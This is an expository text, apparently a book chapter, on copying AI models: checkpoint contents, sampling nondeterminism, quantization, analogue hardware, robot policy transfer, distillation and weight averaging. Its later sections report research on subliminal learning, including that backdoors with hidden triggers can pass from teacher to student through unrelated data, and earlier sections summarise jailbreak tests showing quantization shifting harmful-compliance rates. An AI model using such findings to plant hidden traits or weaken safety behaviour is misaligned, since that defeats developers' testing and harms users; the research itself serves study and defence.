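The argument from present state works only if engineers copy every part of the state that matters, and which parts matter depends on what the copy is for. The engineers may only want the copy to give the same answers now that the original would give to a stranger. They may also want it to remember the same events, such as a meeting with a user last spring. Or they may want to keep training it and have it learn exactly what the original would have learned from the same new data.

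### The parts of a copy

| Part | What happens without it | Which aim requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearly everything the network learned is gone | All three |
| Network code and input encoding | The weights act on the wrong numbers | All three |
| Normalization statistics, if the network has them | Numbers inside the network have the wrong scale | All three |
| Instructions, settings and tools | The copy follows other orders, or cannot look things up | Same answers now |
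| Context of the current conversation | The copy starts the conversation afresh | Same remembered history |
| Memory files | The copy lacks the original's notes on earlier work | Same remembered history |
| Optimizer values and place in the training schedule | The next training steps have the wrong size | Same future learning |
| Stored experience | The copy cannot practice on the original's past attempts | Same future learning |
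| Place in the data and random-number state | Training examples come in a different order | Same future learning |

The weights are by far the largest part a copy needs to give the same answers as the original now, but they are useless alone. A language model's input encoding gives every token a number. If an engineer combined the weights with another model's encoding, the number for "horse" might stand for "seven", and the output would be nonsense. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. Chat software inserts each message into a template that marks who is speaking, and some templates also add the date. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, fixed the date in one model's template because the model would otherwise have received different input on different days.

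Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a convenient range. Some networks, especially those for images, do this with averages recorded during training. These averages are learned but are not weights in the usual sense, so an engineer copying the network can easily overlook them. Most language models instead calculate what they need from the current input, so they have no such averages to copy.

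A system can store its history in several places. Elman's network held the earlier words of a sentence in its internal units, so a copy of its weights alone would lose the beginning of the sentence. A language model stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens of a conversation to avoid processing them again for every new token. A copy can rebuild these results from the full text, apart from small rounding differences, but the full text may include more than the visible text. The harness that helped GPT-5.6 Sol also retained its hidden reasoning, so a copy that got only the visible moves might continue a game badly. Notes from earlier conversations are usually in separate files, which engineers have to copy too.

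### Continuing the training

The factor of 0.05 in the toy example of training is called the learning rate. Developers of large models mostly use a more elaborate optimizer, the part of the program that decides how to change the weights. The most common one, Adam, maintains two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent slopes, and v, the average of their squares. Apart from some small corrections, the size of the change is

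change = learning rate × m / √v

*Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) examines what happens when a training method adds new weights late in training, with both averages at zero. With the usual settings, Adam counts a new slope g for a tenth in m and its square for a thousandth in v. For a positive slope, the first step therefore has

m / √v = 0.1g / √(0.001g²) ≈ 3.2

so the change is about 3.2 times the learning rate, however small the slope. For a weight with a longer history, slopes in opposite directions partly cancel out in m, and the ratio is usually below 1. Adam has a correction that reduces the 3.2 to 1 at the start of training, but it depends on the number of steps so far and has almost no effect late in training. These oversized steps could explain why the loss temporarily rises after the method adds new weights. An engineer who restored a checkpoint's weights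 and step count but not its averages would create the same problem for every weight at once.

Losing Adam's averages may do only modest lasting damage. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, repeatedly interrupted the training of a small language model. When the program restored the full training state, the result was identical to that of uninterrupted training. When it discarded Adam's averages at frequent short interruptions and resumed with smaller steps, the model's final perplexity rose from 24.863 to 25.609. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 25 is like choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. The full state also includes the place in the training schedule, which determines the learning rate. A program that counted idle time as training time would lower the rate too soon.

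To learn exactly what the original would have learned, the copy must also receive the same examples in the same order, which usually depends on random numbers. This probably matters most for an early checkpoint. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even tiny disturbances at the start of training make otherwise identical runs produce different networks, but that this effect shrinks rapidly as training continues.

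Surprisingly, two networks can give the same output for every input and still learn differently. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that only their product affects the output. One version has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 10 and b = 0.1. At the start of training, Adam changes each weight by the learning rate, whatever its size. If the learning rate is 0.01 and both weights need to decrease, the products after one step are

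0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.980

9.99 × 0.09 ≈ 0.899

and the two versions no longer agree. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, made this kind of change to the checkpoint of a language model with 124 million weights, multiplying some blocks of weights and dividing their partners by the same factor. The loss barely changed at first, but after further training the model's perplexity was 3.78 higher than that of an unaltered one. When Kim rebalanced the blocks during training, the difference shrank to 0.02 or less.

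An exact copy of the file and the optimizer values avoids this problem. The problem could affect someone who rearranges a checkpoint for other software and checks only that the outputs are still the same, because matching outputs are not enough evidence that the two versions will learn the same way in further training.

### How long copying takes

A network with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up

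70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 GB

A byte is 8 bits, so this is 1,120 gigabits, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send it in 112 seconds.

A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger. *ZeRO* (2019) explains that Adam commonly needs 12 more bytes for every weight: 4 for m, 4 for v, and 4 for a more precise version of the weight itself, since many changes are too small to register in a 2-byte number. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) also estimates the whole checkpoint at about 14 bytes a weight. For 70 billion weights, the extra data is 840 GB and the total is 980 GB, which takes about 13 minutes to send. Some training programs use less. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 8 extra bytes a weight when m and v take 2 bytes each, which would reduce the total to 700 GB.

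Measured checkpoints fit this estimate well. For a model with 7 billion weights, *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimizer values. Settings, random seeds and other small items took up about 40 MB, but the training program needs them to restart correctly.

Training a model takes far longer than copying it. Maurya and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights that took 54 days to train on about 16,000 GPUs. At 2 bytes per weight, the finished model is 810 GB, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send in 10.8 minutes. Training took about 7,200 times as long and used about 20 million GPU-hours.

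Llama 3's training also relied on copying. It had a failure every 2.8 hours on average, or about 460 in 54 days. After a failure that stops a run, engineers normally load the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continue from there. If most of these failures stopped the run, Llama 3 was restored from a saved copy hundreds of times before its training finished.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

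Even a perfect copy may answer a question differently from the original, just as the original may answer differently when someone asks it twice. One reason is the random choice of tokens, called sampling. The network gives every possible next token a score, s, and the probability of choosing that token is proportional to

e^(s/T)

where T is the temperature, which works much as it does in simulated annealing. If only two tokens are in the running and their scores differ by 1, the software chooses the better one 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99 percent of the time at 0.2. At temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest score. Above zero, two instances can make the same random choices if they use the same seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option to set a seed for each request.

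One would expect temperature zero to remove all variation, but it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Then 1,234 becomes 1,230 and 1,238 becomes 1,240, so the order of additions matters:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240

GPUs keep more digits than this, but a network adds up a huge number of products, and the order can vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the main cause in language models is the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software divides the additions among a GPU's many cores differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. The article rejects the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, because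 language models usually generate text without any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

The company tested this with a version of Qwen3 that has 235 billion weights. It gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in their scores can change which one the model chooses, and from then on it is continuing a different text.

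The remedy was to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the computation was slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds with an improved version. The improved version therefore took 62 percent longer than the standard software. LMSYS later reduced the slowdown to 34 percent on average in its own software.

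The remedy doesn't guarantee identical answers on different hardware. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) lists the type of GPU among the factors that can change the order of additions. More precise arithmetic helps, but according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) it cannot rule out differences, because computers still have to round. In ordinary use, it seems reasonable to ask only that a copy's answers differ from the original's no more than the original's own answers differ from one run to the next.

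### Storing weights with fewer bits

Many people who run a model on a laptop or phone use a quantized version, which has fewer bits per weight. With 4 bits, a weight can have only sixteen values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, for example, the program can use the sixteen multiples of 0.1 in that range and store both 0.34 and 0.27 as 0.3. It also has to store the scale for each group, so a common 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per weight. This reduces the model with 70 billion weights from 140 GB to about 39 GB. The result is an approximation, and nobody can recover the original weights from it.

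Ordinary tests detect little damage from quantization. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared five models before and after quantization and found that accuracy on reasoning tests fell by at most 3.1 percentage points. The paper warns against concluding from this that quantization is safe.

A copy can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. If each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the number they both get right can be anywhere from 20 to 60. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if both have accuracy α, the share of questions they both answer correctly is at least 2α − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most α.

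Their measurements are harder to interpret. One Llama model's accuracy on a science test dropped from 81 to 64 percent at 8 bits but hardly changed between 8 and 3 bits. If rounding were the cause, I would expect accuracy to fall further at 3 bits, so I suspect that they did not test the original and the quantized versions under the same conditions.

Kaya's experiments, which had better controls, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights at temperature zero. Storing the weights at 8 bits hardly changed the probabilities the models gave to a set of reference texts. But when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the models continue, only 7 to 35 percent of the 8-bit models' replies matched the originals' word for word. Another model classified each reply as harmful or not, and its classification changed for 3 to 10 percent of the requests.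 These changes went in both directions, so the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same.

At 4 bits, two of the models changed more systematically, and in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. Kaya's own labels for a sample of the replies suggested a larger increase, though with much uncertainty. Llama-3.2-3B showed no such change, but when it could begin its own reply, it complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

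Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These had almost no effect on average, whereas reversing the sign of the real errors also reversed the direction of the estimated change. The effect therefore depended on the pattern of the rounding errors, not just their size. Another 4-bit format, made with different software, caused no significant change in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. Larger models may behave differently, but these results are good evidence that knowing the number of bits isn't enough to predict how a quantized model will behave.

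### Checking a copy

The easiest check is a checksum, a short code computed from all the bytes in a file. If two files have the same checksum of a modern, longer kind, they are almost certainly identical. But the checksum of a weights file cannot detect a wrong template, a missing memory file or a different temperature, because none of these is in that file. It also cannot show whether a quantized copy is good, because the bytes of a quantized copy should differ from the original's.

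Engineers can also give both systems the same texts and compare their probabilities for each next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) uses token probabilities to study nondeterminism because they are a finer measure than the generated text. Two systems may choose the same token with quite different probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) points out that a verifier can demand exactly equal results if the model, software and device are fixed and the kernels always add in the same order. Otherwise, the verifier needs to know how much variation is normal.

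An average over many tokens can hide a change in the few that matter, such as those that begin a refusal. When Kaya applied half the real rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the probabilities the model gave to harmless reference texts hardly changed, but the share of jailbreak prompts it complied with fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Behavioral tests can detect such a change if they include the right prompts. The engineers should give the original and the copy the same prompts under the same conditions and count how often the answers change in each direction. They also need a baseline for how often answers change. At 8 bits, up to a tenth of the verdicts changed without any clear effect on the overall rate, so a changed verdict on a single request meant little. Even a well-designed comparison covers only the kinds of behavior that someone thought to test.

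A copy without its memory files may do well on general questions, so engineers should also ask it about things that only those files contain. To check whether the copy will learn as the original does, they can train both on the same examples in the same order and compare the weights after a few steps. This test would reveal the difference in Kim's altered checkpoint, which a comparison of outputs before training resumed would miss.

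## Can learning be moved to different hardware, a different body or a different network?

An exact copy of a checkpoint works on a new computer because both computers do the same arithmetic with the weights, apart from small rounding differences. Copying is not enough when the recipient would behave differently with the same weights or cannot use them at all. An analogue chip may multiply by slightly wrong amounts, a second robot may have a longer arm, and the weights may not fit a network with a different design. Engineers then have to convert what the original learned, give the recipient some practice of its own, or train it to imitate the original.

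### Learning that dies with its hardware

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used the term "mortal computation" for machines whose learning would be useless on any other device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes his explanation that the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the computation cannot outlast the hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because the same weights run on any suitable machine.

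In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says that digital chips need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. He says an analogue computer could use very little power if it learned to exploit the peculiarities of its own parts.

The toy network that learned to turn 2 into 6 shows what this does to copying. Suppose that an analogue device, because of a flaw in its manufacture, applies only 80 percent of any weight. To multiply by 3, it has to learn a weight of 3.75. If an engineer copies this weight to a device that applies 110 percent, the output is

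2 × 1.1 × 3.75 = 8.25

instead of 6. The second device needs a weight of about 2.73. An engineer who had measured both devices could work this out, but Hinton wants a learning procedure that works without a good model of the hardware, so nobody may have measured anything.

Kleiner points out two ways to read Hinton's idea of mortal computation. Either an outside programmer merely does not know the whole computation, or the computation relies on physical properties that go beyond what an ordinary computer program does. On the first reading, better measurement might make it possible to copy a mortal computation.

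Without such measurements, Hinton says, a younger analogue computer can still learn to mimic the outputs of an older one, but "education is a slow and painful process". Digital agents, by contrast, can run as identical copies and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton adds that backpropagation, the standard way of computing the slopes for all the weights, scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analogue hardware. He concludes that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge.

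*Mortal Computation* (2023) is more favorable to mortal machines and argues that research on artificial general intelligence may have to consider them. It emphasizes their advantages given problems such as climate change. Lower energy use would be a good reason to build mortal machines, but it does not show that copyable machines can't reach the same abilities.

In *Hinton*, the LessWrong user "the gears to ascension" (2023) objected that imitation is not the only possible way to pass on such learning. Engineers might scan the old chip, use a trained program to convert the scan for the new chip, and then also let the new chip imitate the old one. The user conceded that the result would be inexact, because a system that has learned to use its own errors will not work the same way with different ones. Nobody has tried this on a large mortal computer, but the suggestion is plausible, since a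 rough copy would leave less for the new chip to learn.

### Digital weights on analogue chips

Engineers have moved ordinary digital weights onto analogue chips, which at least tests whether analogue hardware rules out copying. They do this mainly for efficiency, because computers spend much of their time and energy moving weights between memory and processor. In an analogue array, each memory cell represents a weight by its conductance, or how easily current passes through it. A voltage represents the input, so the current through each cell is proportional to the input times the weight, and the currents from a column of cells add up in a shared wire. The array can therefore multiply and add without moving the weights. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency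 of an NVIDIA A100, a widely used GPU, for models that fit on the arrays.

The array makes errors at several points. Nobody can set a conductance exactly, each reading is a little noisy, and the converters between digital and analogue signals have few levels. The stored values also drift. In phase-change memory, a cell's conductance depends on how much of its material is in a glassy, poorly conducting state. *Effect of Peierls-like distortions on transport in amorphous phase change devices* relates the drift to the slow aging of this glass, which further raises its resistance. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, review remedies, including error-correcting codes and splitting the bits of one number across several cells.

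The results on real chips are encouraging. Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, took a speech recognition network with 45 million weights and wrote them to more than 140 million memory devices on five chips, without retraining. The network got 7.452 percent of words wrong in its digital form and 9.475 percent on the chips. After the devices had drifted for more than a week without recalibration, the error rate was 9.894 percent. The researchers had first identified the layers most sensitive to errors, then kept the most sensitive one digital and stored some of the others in a way that cancels fixed flaws in the circuits. The experiment therefore does not show that any network can be loaded without preparation.

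In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues (2025) did the same with a small language model whose 7.1 million weights fit on one chip. Its average accuracy was 1.8 percent below that of the digital version. Drift reduced accuracy by roughly 5 percent over 30 days, but by less than 1 percent when the engineers recalibrated the chip. Fine-tuning the weights in advance to tolerate the hardware's errors improved average accuracy by 4.4 percent.

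Modern language models are much larger, but studies of language models on analogue hardware long used small ones. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that earlier work used models with 1 to 3 billion weights. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues retrained models of about this size to cope with noise and coarse converters. Under these conditions, the retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights. But the retraining took billions of tokens, according to Karfakis and Gupta, who looked for a way to avoid retraining.

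Karfakis and Gupta simulated models with up to 14 billion weights. On one type of memory, a day after programming, the accuracy of the language model Phi-4 on a set of multiple-choice tests fell from 74.4 percent to 27.0 percent, which is close to guessing. Their method raised it to 72.2 percent without training any weights. It relies on the fact that the same calculation can have many forms. If R is a matrix that mixes numbers together and Rᵀ is the matrix that undoes the mixing, then

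W x = Rᵀ (R W x)

The engineers store the mixed weights, R W, on the array, and a digital circuit applies Rᵀ to the result. This is mathematically equivalent to using W directly, but it reduces errors on an analogue array because the largest weight determines the scale for all the others. Suppose four weights are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the array's errors are about 1 percent of the largest weight, or 0.08. A suitable R turns these weights into 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the errors shrink to 0.04, and undoing the mixing does not enlarge them. Mixing also evens out the outputs, so the converters need to cover a smaller range.

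The new method was nearly as good as retraining. In a reproduction of the tests by Büchel and colleagues, the language model Phi-3-mini scored 72.9 percent with unmodified weights, 78.4 percent with the new method and 79.7 percent with retraining. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 36.4, 42.8 and 45.5 percent. Small language models generally remained further behind their digital versions. These results still have to be confirmed on real chips, and in the simulated systems digital circuits handled some operations, including parts of the attention mechanism.

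These results show that learning does not become mortal just because it runs on analogue hardware. They do not refute Hinton, because the engineers started with known digital weights and tried hard to suppress the chip's quirks, whereas his mortal computer would learn to use them. For now, a builder can apparently get much of the energy saving without giving up copying, so a mortal machine would need some further advantage to justify the loss.

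Copying can also be combined with a short period of training on the new device. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a method that leaves a model's pretrained weights unchanged on the analogue arrays and trains a small set of added weights to handle both a new task and the hardware's errors. The method improved fine-tuning for models with 1 and 8 billion weights under noisy conditions. The added weights may suit only the device they were trained on, but the device still gets most of its knowledge by copying.

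### The same skill in another body

A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns sensor readings into commands for its motors. Even when the digital weights are exactly the same, the policy can fail on another robot because the readings and commands no longer mean the same thing. If a camera points 2 degrees away from where it pointed in training, an object 60 centimeters away appears to be displaced by

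60 × tan 2° ≈ 2.1 centimeters

which is enough to miss a small handle. Two robots of the same model can differ this much if someone has knocked one of the cameras. They can also differ in the friction of their joints or the wear on their motors, so the same command moves one arm farther than the other.

If engineers can describe the difference with a few numbers, calibration is the simplest remedy. The robot might touch several markers at known positions, and a program would compare those positions with the camera's measurements to correct later ones. But parts keep wearing after calibration, and friction may depend on temperature or the arm's load, so a fixed correction can become inaccurate.

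Randomized simulation prepares the policy for differences that nobody has measured. The simulator changes friction, weights, delays and camera positions from one practice attempt to the next. The policy must learn movements that work across the whole range, or infer the current conditions from the robot's recent movements. This makes the policy less dependent on one body, but it may also be slower or more cautious than a policy trained for a single robot. Randomization helps only with the kinds of variation that the engineers thought to simulate.

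Moving a policy between robots with different limbs is harder. A policy for an arm with seven joints and a gripper may produce eight numbers at each step, while a five-fingered hand may need twenty. The eight numbers don't specify what the extra fingers should do. The gradual series of simulated robots between a hand and a gripper was one solution, but it required new practice at every stage.

Another approach is to train one policy on many bodies. Researchers from 21 institutions released *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collection of more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, along with trained checkpoints. Google DeepMind listed "motion transfer" among the advances in the subtitle of its report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025).

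Large shared datasets have not solved the problem by themselves. Zha and colleagues (2026) write in *LAP* that models which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements are still closely tied to the robots they trained on, and usually need costly fine-tuning for a new one. Their model describes small movements in ordinary language, so it can use what it learned from text and images before it controlled a robot. A phrase about where the hand should go also presumably applies to more bodies than a list of joint angles does. Without fine-tuning, the model succeeded in just over half of its attempts on average on robots it had never encountered. That was about twice the rate of the best earlier models, but it would still be poor for a household robot.

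*Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a shared code for movements that a program can turn into commands for different robot hands. On every hand and task tested, this worked at least as well as the common practice of geometrically converting one hand's positions into another's. The gains were largest in tasks that require delicate coordination of the fingers.

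Sometimes only part of a skill needs to be transferred between bodies. The model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) learns to predict both what its camera will show and which actions to take. When the experimenters added videos of a different robot, without its motor commands, the model's average progress on unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3 to 55.4 percent. The model could learn what a successful task looks like from the videos, while it learned how to move from its own robot's data. Both robots had two arms with similar grippers, and videos of people helped less.

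A system can also start its own practice from what others have learned. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and colleagues (2026) simulated robots made of up to 25 soft and rigid blocks. Every block contained a copy of the same small network, with 321 adjustable numbers, so one robot's controller fitted any other robot. A program evolved the bodies over 50 generations, and each new robot could test 50 controllers. In the comparison group, each robot began with a controller that had evolved along with its body and included nothing its parent had learned. The other robots began with eight controllers that had already worked for robots in the previous generation.

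The experimenters tried seven ways of choosing these teachers, and six led to significantly better robots on at least three of the four tasks. The exception was taking all eight controllers from one robot picked at random. Choosing teachers with bodies similar to the learner's worked no better than choosing the most successful ones. De Bruin and colleagues suspect that the bodies were too alike for similarity to matter. The study therefore provides little evidence about transfer between, for example, a walking robot and a wheeled one.

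In a separate test with eight fixed bodies, robots without inherited controllers caught up after many more trials. Inheritance reduced the practice needed but didn't raise the level the robots could eventually reach. Needing fewer trials matters more for real robots, because every trial takes time and wears out the machine.

### Why weights don't fit another network

Networks have nothing like a wheel or an arm, but a weight still depends on the network around it. If one network has 70 units in a layer and another has 100, the tables of weights have different sizes, so an engineer cannot simply load one into the other. Matching sizes don't solve the problem either, as a very small example shows. Suppose two networks both compute 2x + 5y from the inputs x and y:

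Network A: h₁ = x, h₂ = y, output = 2h₁ + 5h₂

Network B: h₁ = y, h₂ = x, output = 5h₁ + 2h₂

Suppose networks A and B both compute 2x + 5y, but A's first hidden unit holds x and its second holds y, while B's hold them in the opposite order. The networks behave identically. But if an engineer copies A's output weights into B, B computes 2y + 5x. For x = 1 and y = 0, it now gives 5 instead of 2. The engineer could fix this by swapping the two weights. In large networks with different designs or random seeds, a unit in one network may have no match in the other.

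Distillation avoids this problem by training one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, so their weights need not correspond. Hinton and colleagues proposed the usual form in 2015, and it is essentially the education he later described for analogue computers. Suppose a teacher network that classifies pictures gives a photograph a score of 4 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 1, its probabilities are 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent, and raising the temperature to 2 evens these out to 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The student can learn from these probabilities that this dog looks more like a wolf than a truck, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

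Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the loss, which one can write as

loss = −T² × (p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

where T is the temperature, p₁, p₂ and so on are the teacher's probabilities for each answer, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets are equal. The factor T² keeps the corrections from becoming too small at high temperatures. Developers often add the usual loss for the correct labels. For a language model, they can also leave out the probabilities and simply train the student on text that the teacher wrote.

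### What a student fails to learn

In theory, a student with enough capacity could learn to match its teacher perfectly. Stanton and colleagues tested this with students of the same design as their teachers. Copying the weights would be easier than distillation in this case, but the test shows how much imitation loses even when the student is certainly large enough.

With a small network for recognizing handwritten digits and plenty of examples, the student chose the same answer as the teacher more than 99 percent of the time. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement was far lower, even when the experimenters added artificial pictures. The student often failed to match the teacher even on the pictures it had trained on, so the mismatch was at least partly due to the training procedure. The student was sometimes more accurate than the teacher, which would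 be impossible if it had imitated the teacher perfectly.

Later work has not removed this gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also compared students with teachers of the same design, and their agreement was always below 100 percent. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on mathematical reasoning and instruction following, and found that how closely a student's reasoning resembled the teacher's was only weakly related to how well the student performed. This may not matter to a developer who wants a cheap model that answers correctly, but it matters more if people chose the teacher for the way it reasons.

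The same applies to a teacher that people trust because it is unsure when it should be. According to *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), distillation introduces its own systematic distortions, whatever the teacher's strengths, and the student's uncertainty can diverge from the teacher's. A student might therefore get most answers right but be confident on questions where its teacher would have been unsure.

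### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire things from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The experimenters give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
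2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as to continue a sequence of numbers.
3. The experimenters fine-tune a student on these requests and responses.
4. They ask the student about the trait, and find that it now prefers cats too.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that the effect occurred even after filtering had removed explicit references to the animal. Cloud and colleagues explained it by the starting point that teacher and student shared. A network with two weights, a and b, shows the idea. Let its output on number tasks be a + b and its score for "cat" be b, and let both weights start at 1. The experimenters train the teacher to like cats, which raises its b to 1.3. Its output on number tasks consequently rises from 2 to 2.3. A student that still has the original weights now trains on this output with the loss

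(a + b − 2.3)²

The slope is −0.6 for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise to 1.06, and so does the student's score for "cat", although the student has trained only on numbers. In a different network that computed its score for "cat" as 2 − b, the same training would lower the score. Real networks are far more complicated, but Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, imitation moves a student toward its teacher if both started from the same weights. In their experiments, the trait did not pass between models that had started from different weights.

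Researchers have since disagreed about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. In its account, the trait shifts the teacher's numbers in an essentially random way, and only a student with the same internal structures can recover the trait from the shift. A shared start would be unnecessary only if training on similar data produced the same structures in different networks.

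Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that training does this to some extent. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had trained several versions with different starting weights or data. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal and, as controls, trained other students on numbers from teachers without this preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median increase among those students.

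| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
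| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require the teacher and student to share starting weights, but it is much stronger when they are the same model. In OLMo, shared data seemed to help at least as much as shared starting weights. During pretraining, the ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to pick one up, so some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students.

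The hidden signal can be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones that kept the frequency of each number. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, which means that number frequencies alone carried much of the preference. In OLMo, only 5 to 36 percent remained. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes work by other researchers, who traced most of the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. When they excluded these tokens from training, the transfer mostly disappeared.

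A developer who removes every mention of a trait from a student's training data therefore cannot be sure that the student won't acquire it. The risk is greatest when developers train one version of a base model on text written by another version, which is common. Choosing a teacher with an unrelated base model reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* mentions recent work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a broad range of topics.

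Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that backdoors can pass to a student in the same way. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests may not reveal it. The trait may also change during transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with a favorite color often made its student more likely to name a related color, so testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait may miss the effect.

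Developers can also examine the student itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that compares the changes in a student's weights with directions that correspond to particular words in the base model. The method doesn't need the teacher's output to identify traits the student acquired, so it would help a developer who has no record of that output.

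## What happens when copies go on learning?

Suppose a developer starts two instances from one checkpoint and continues training both, one on legal documents and the other on medical records. Their weights differ slightly after the first step, because each update depends on the data. After many steps, each may have learned things that the other has not, and they may answer the same question differently, so a test of one copy is weaker evidence about the other.

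The developer can keep the copies alike by freezing their weights, which *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes as the usual practice for language models. But frozen copies also repeat the same mistakes until the developer releases a new version.

Copies that learn separately can adapt to their own users, but each has to learn for itself what another copy has already learned. A developer might therefore want the copies to pool what they learn.

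### Averaging after every step

Hinton claims that thousands of copies of a digital agent can each study different data and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt from CEOInterviews, he adds that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

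A network with one weight shows how this works. Two copies start at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.05. One copy's data give a slope of −16 and the other's a slope of −8, so on their own they would move to 1.8 and 1.4. If they average their changes, both move to 1.6. A single network that trained on both sets of data would use the average slope, −12, and arrive at the same place:

1 − 0.05 × (−12) = 1.6

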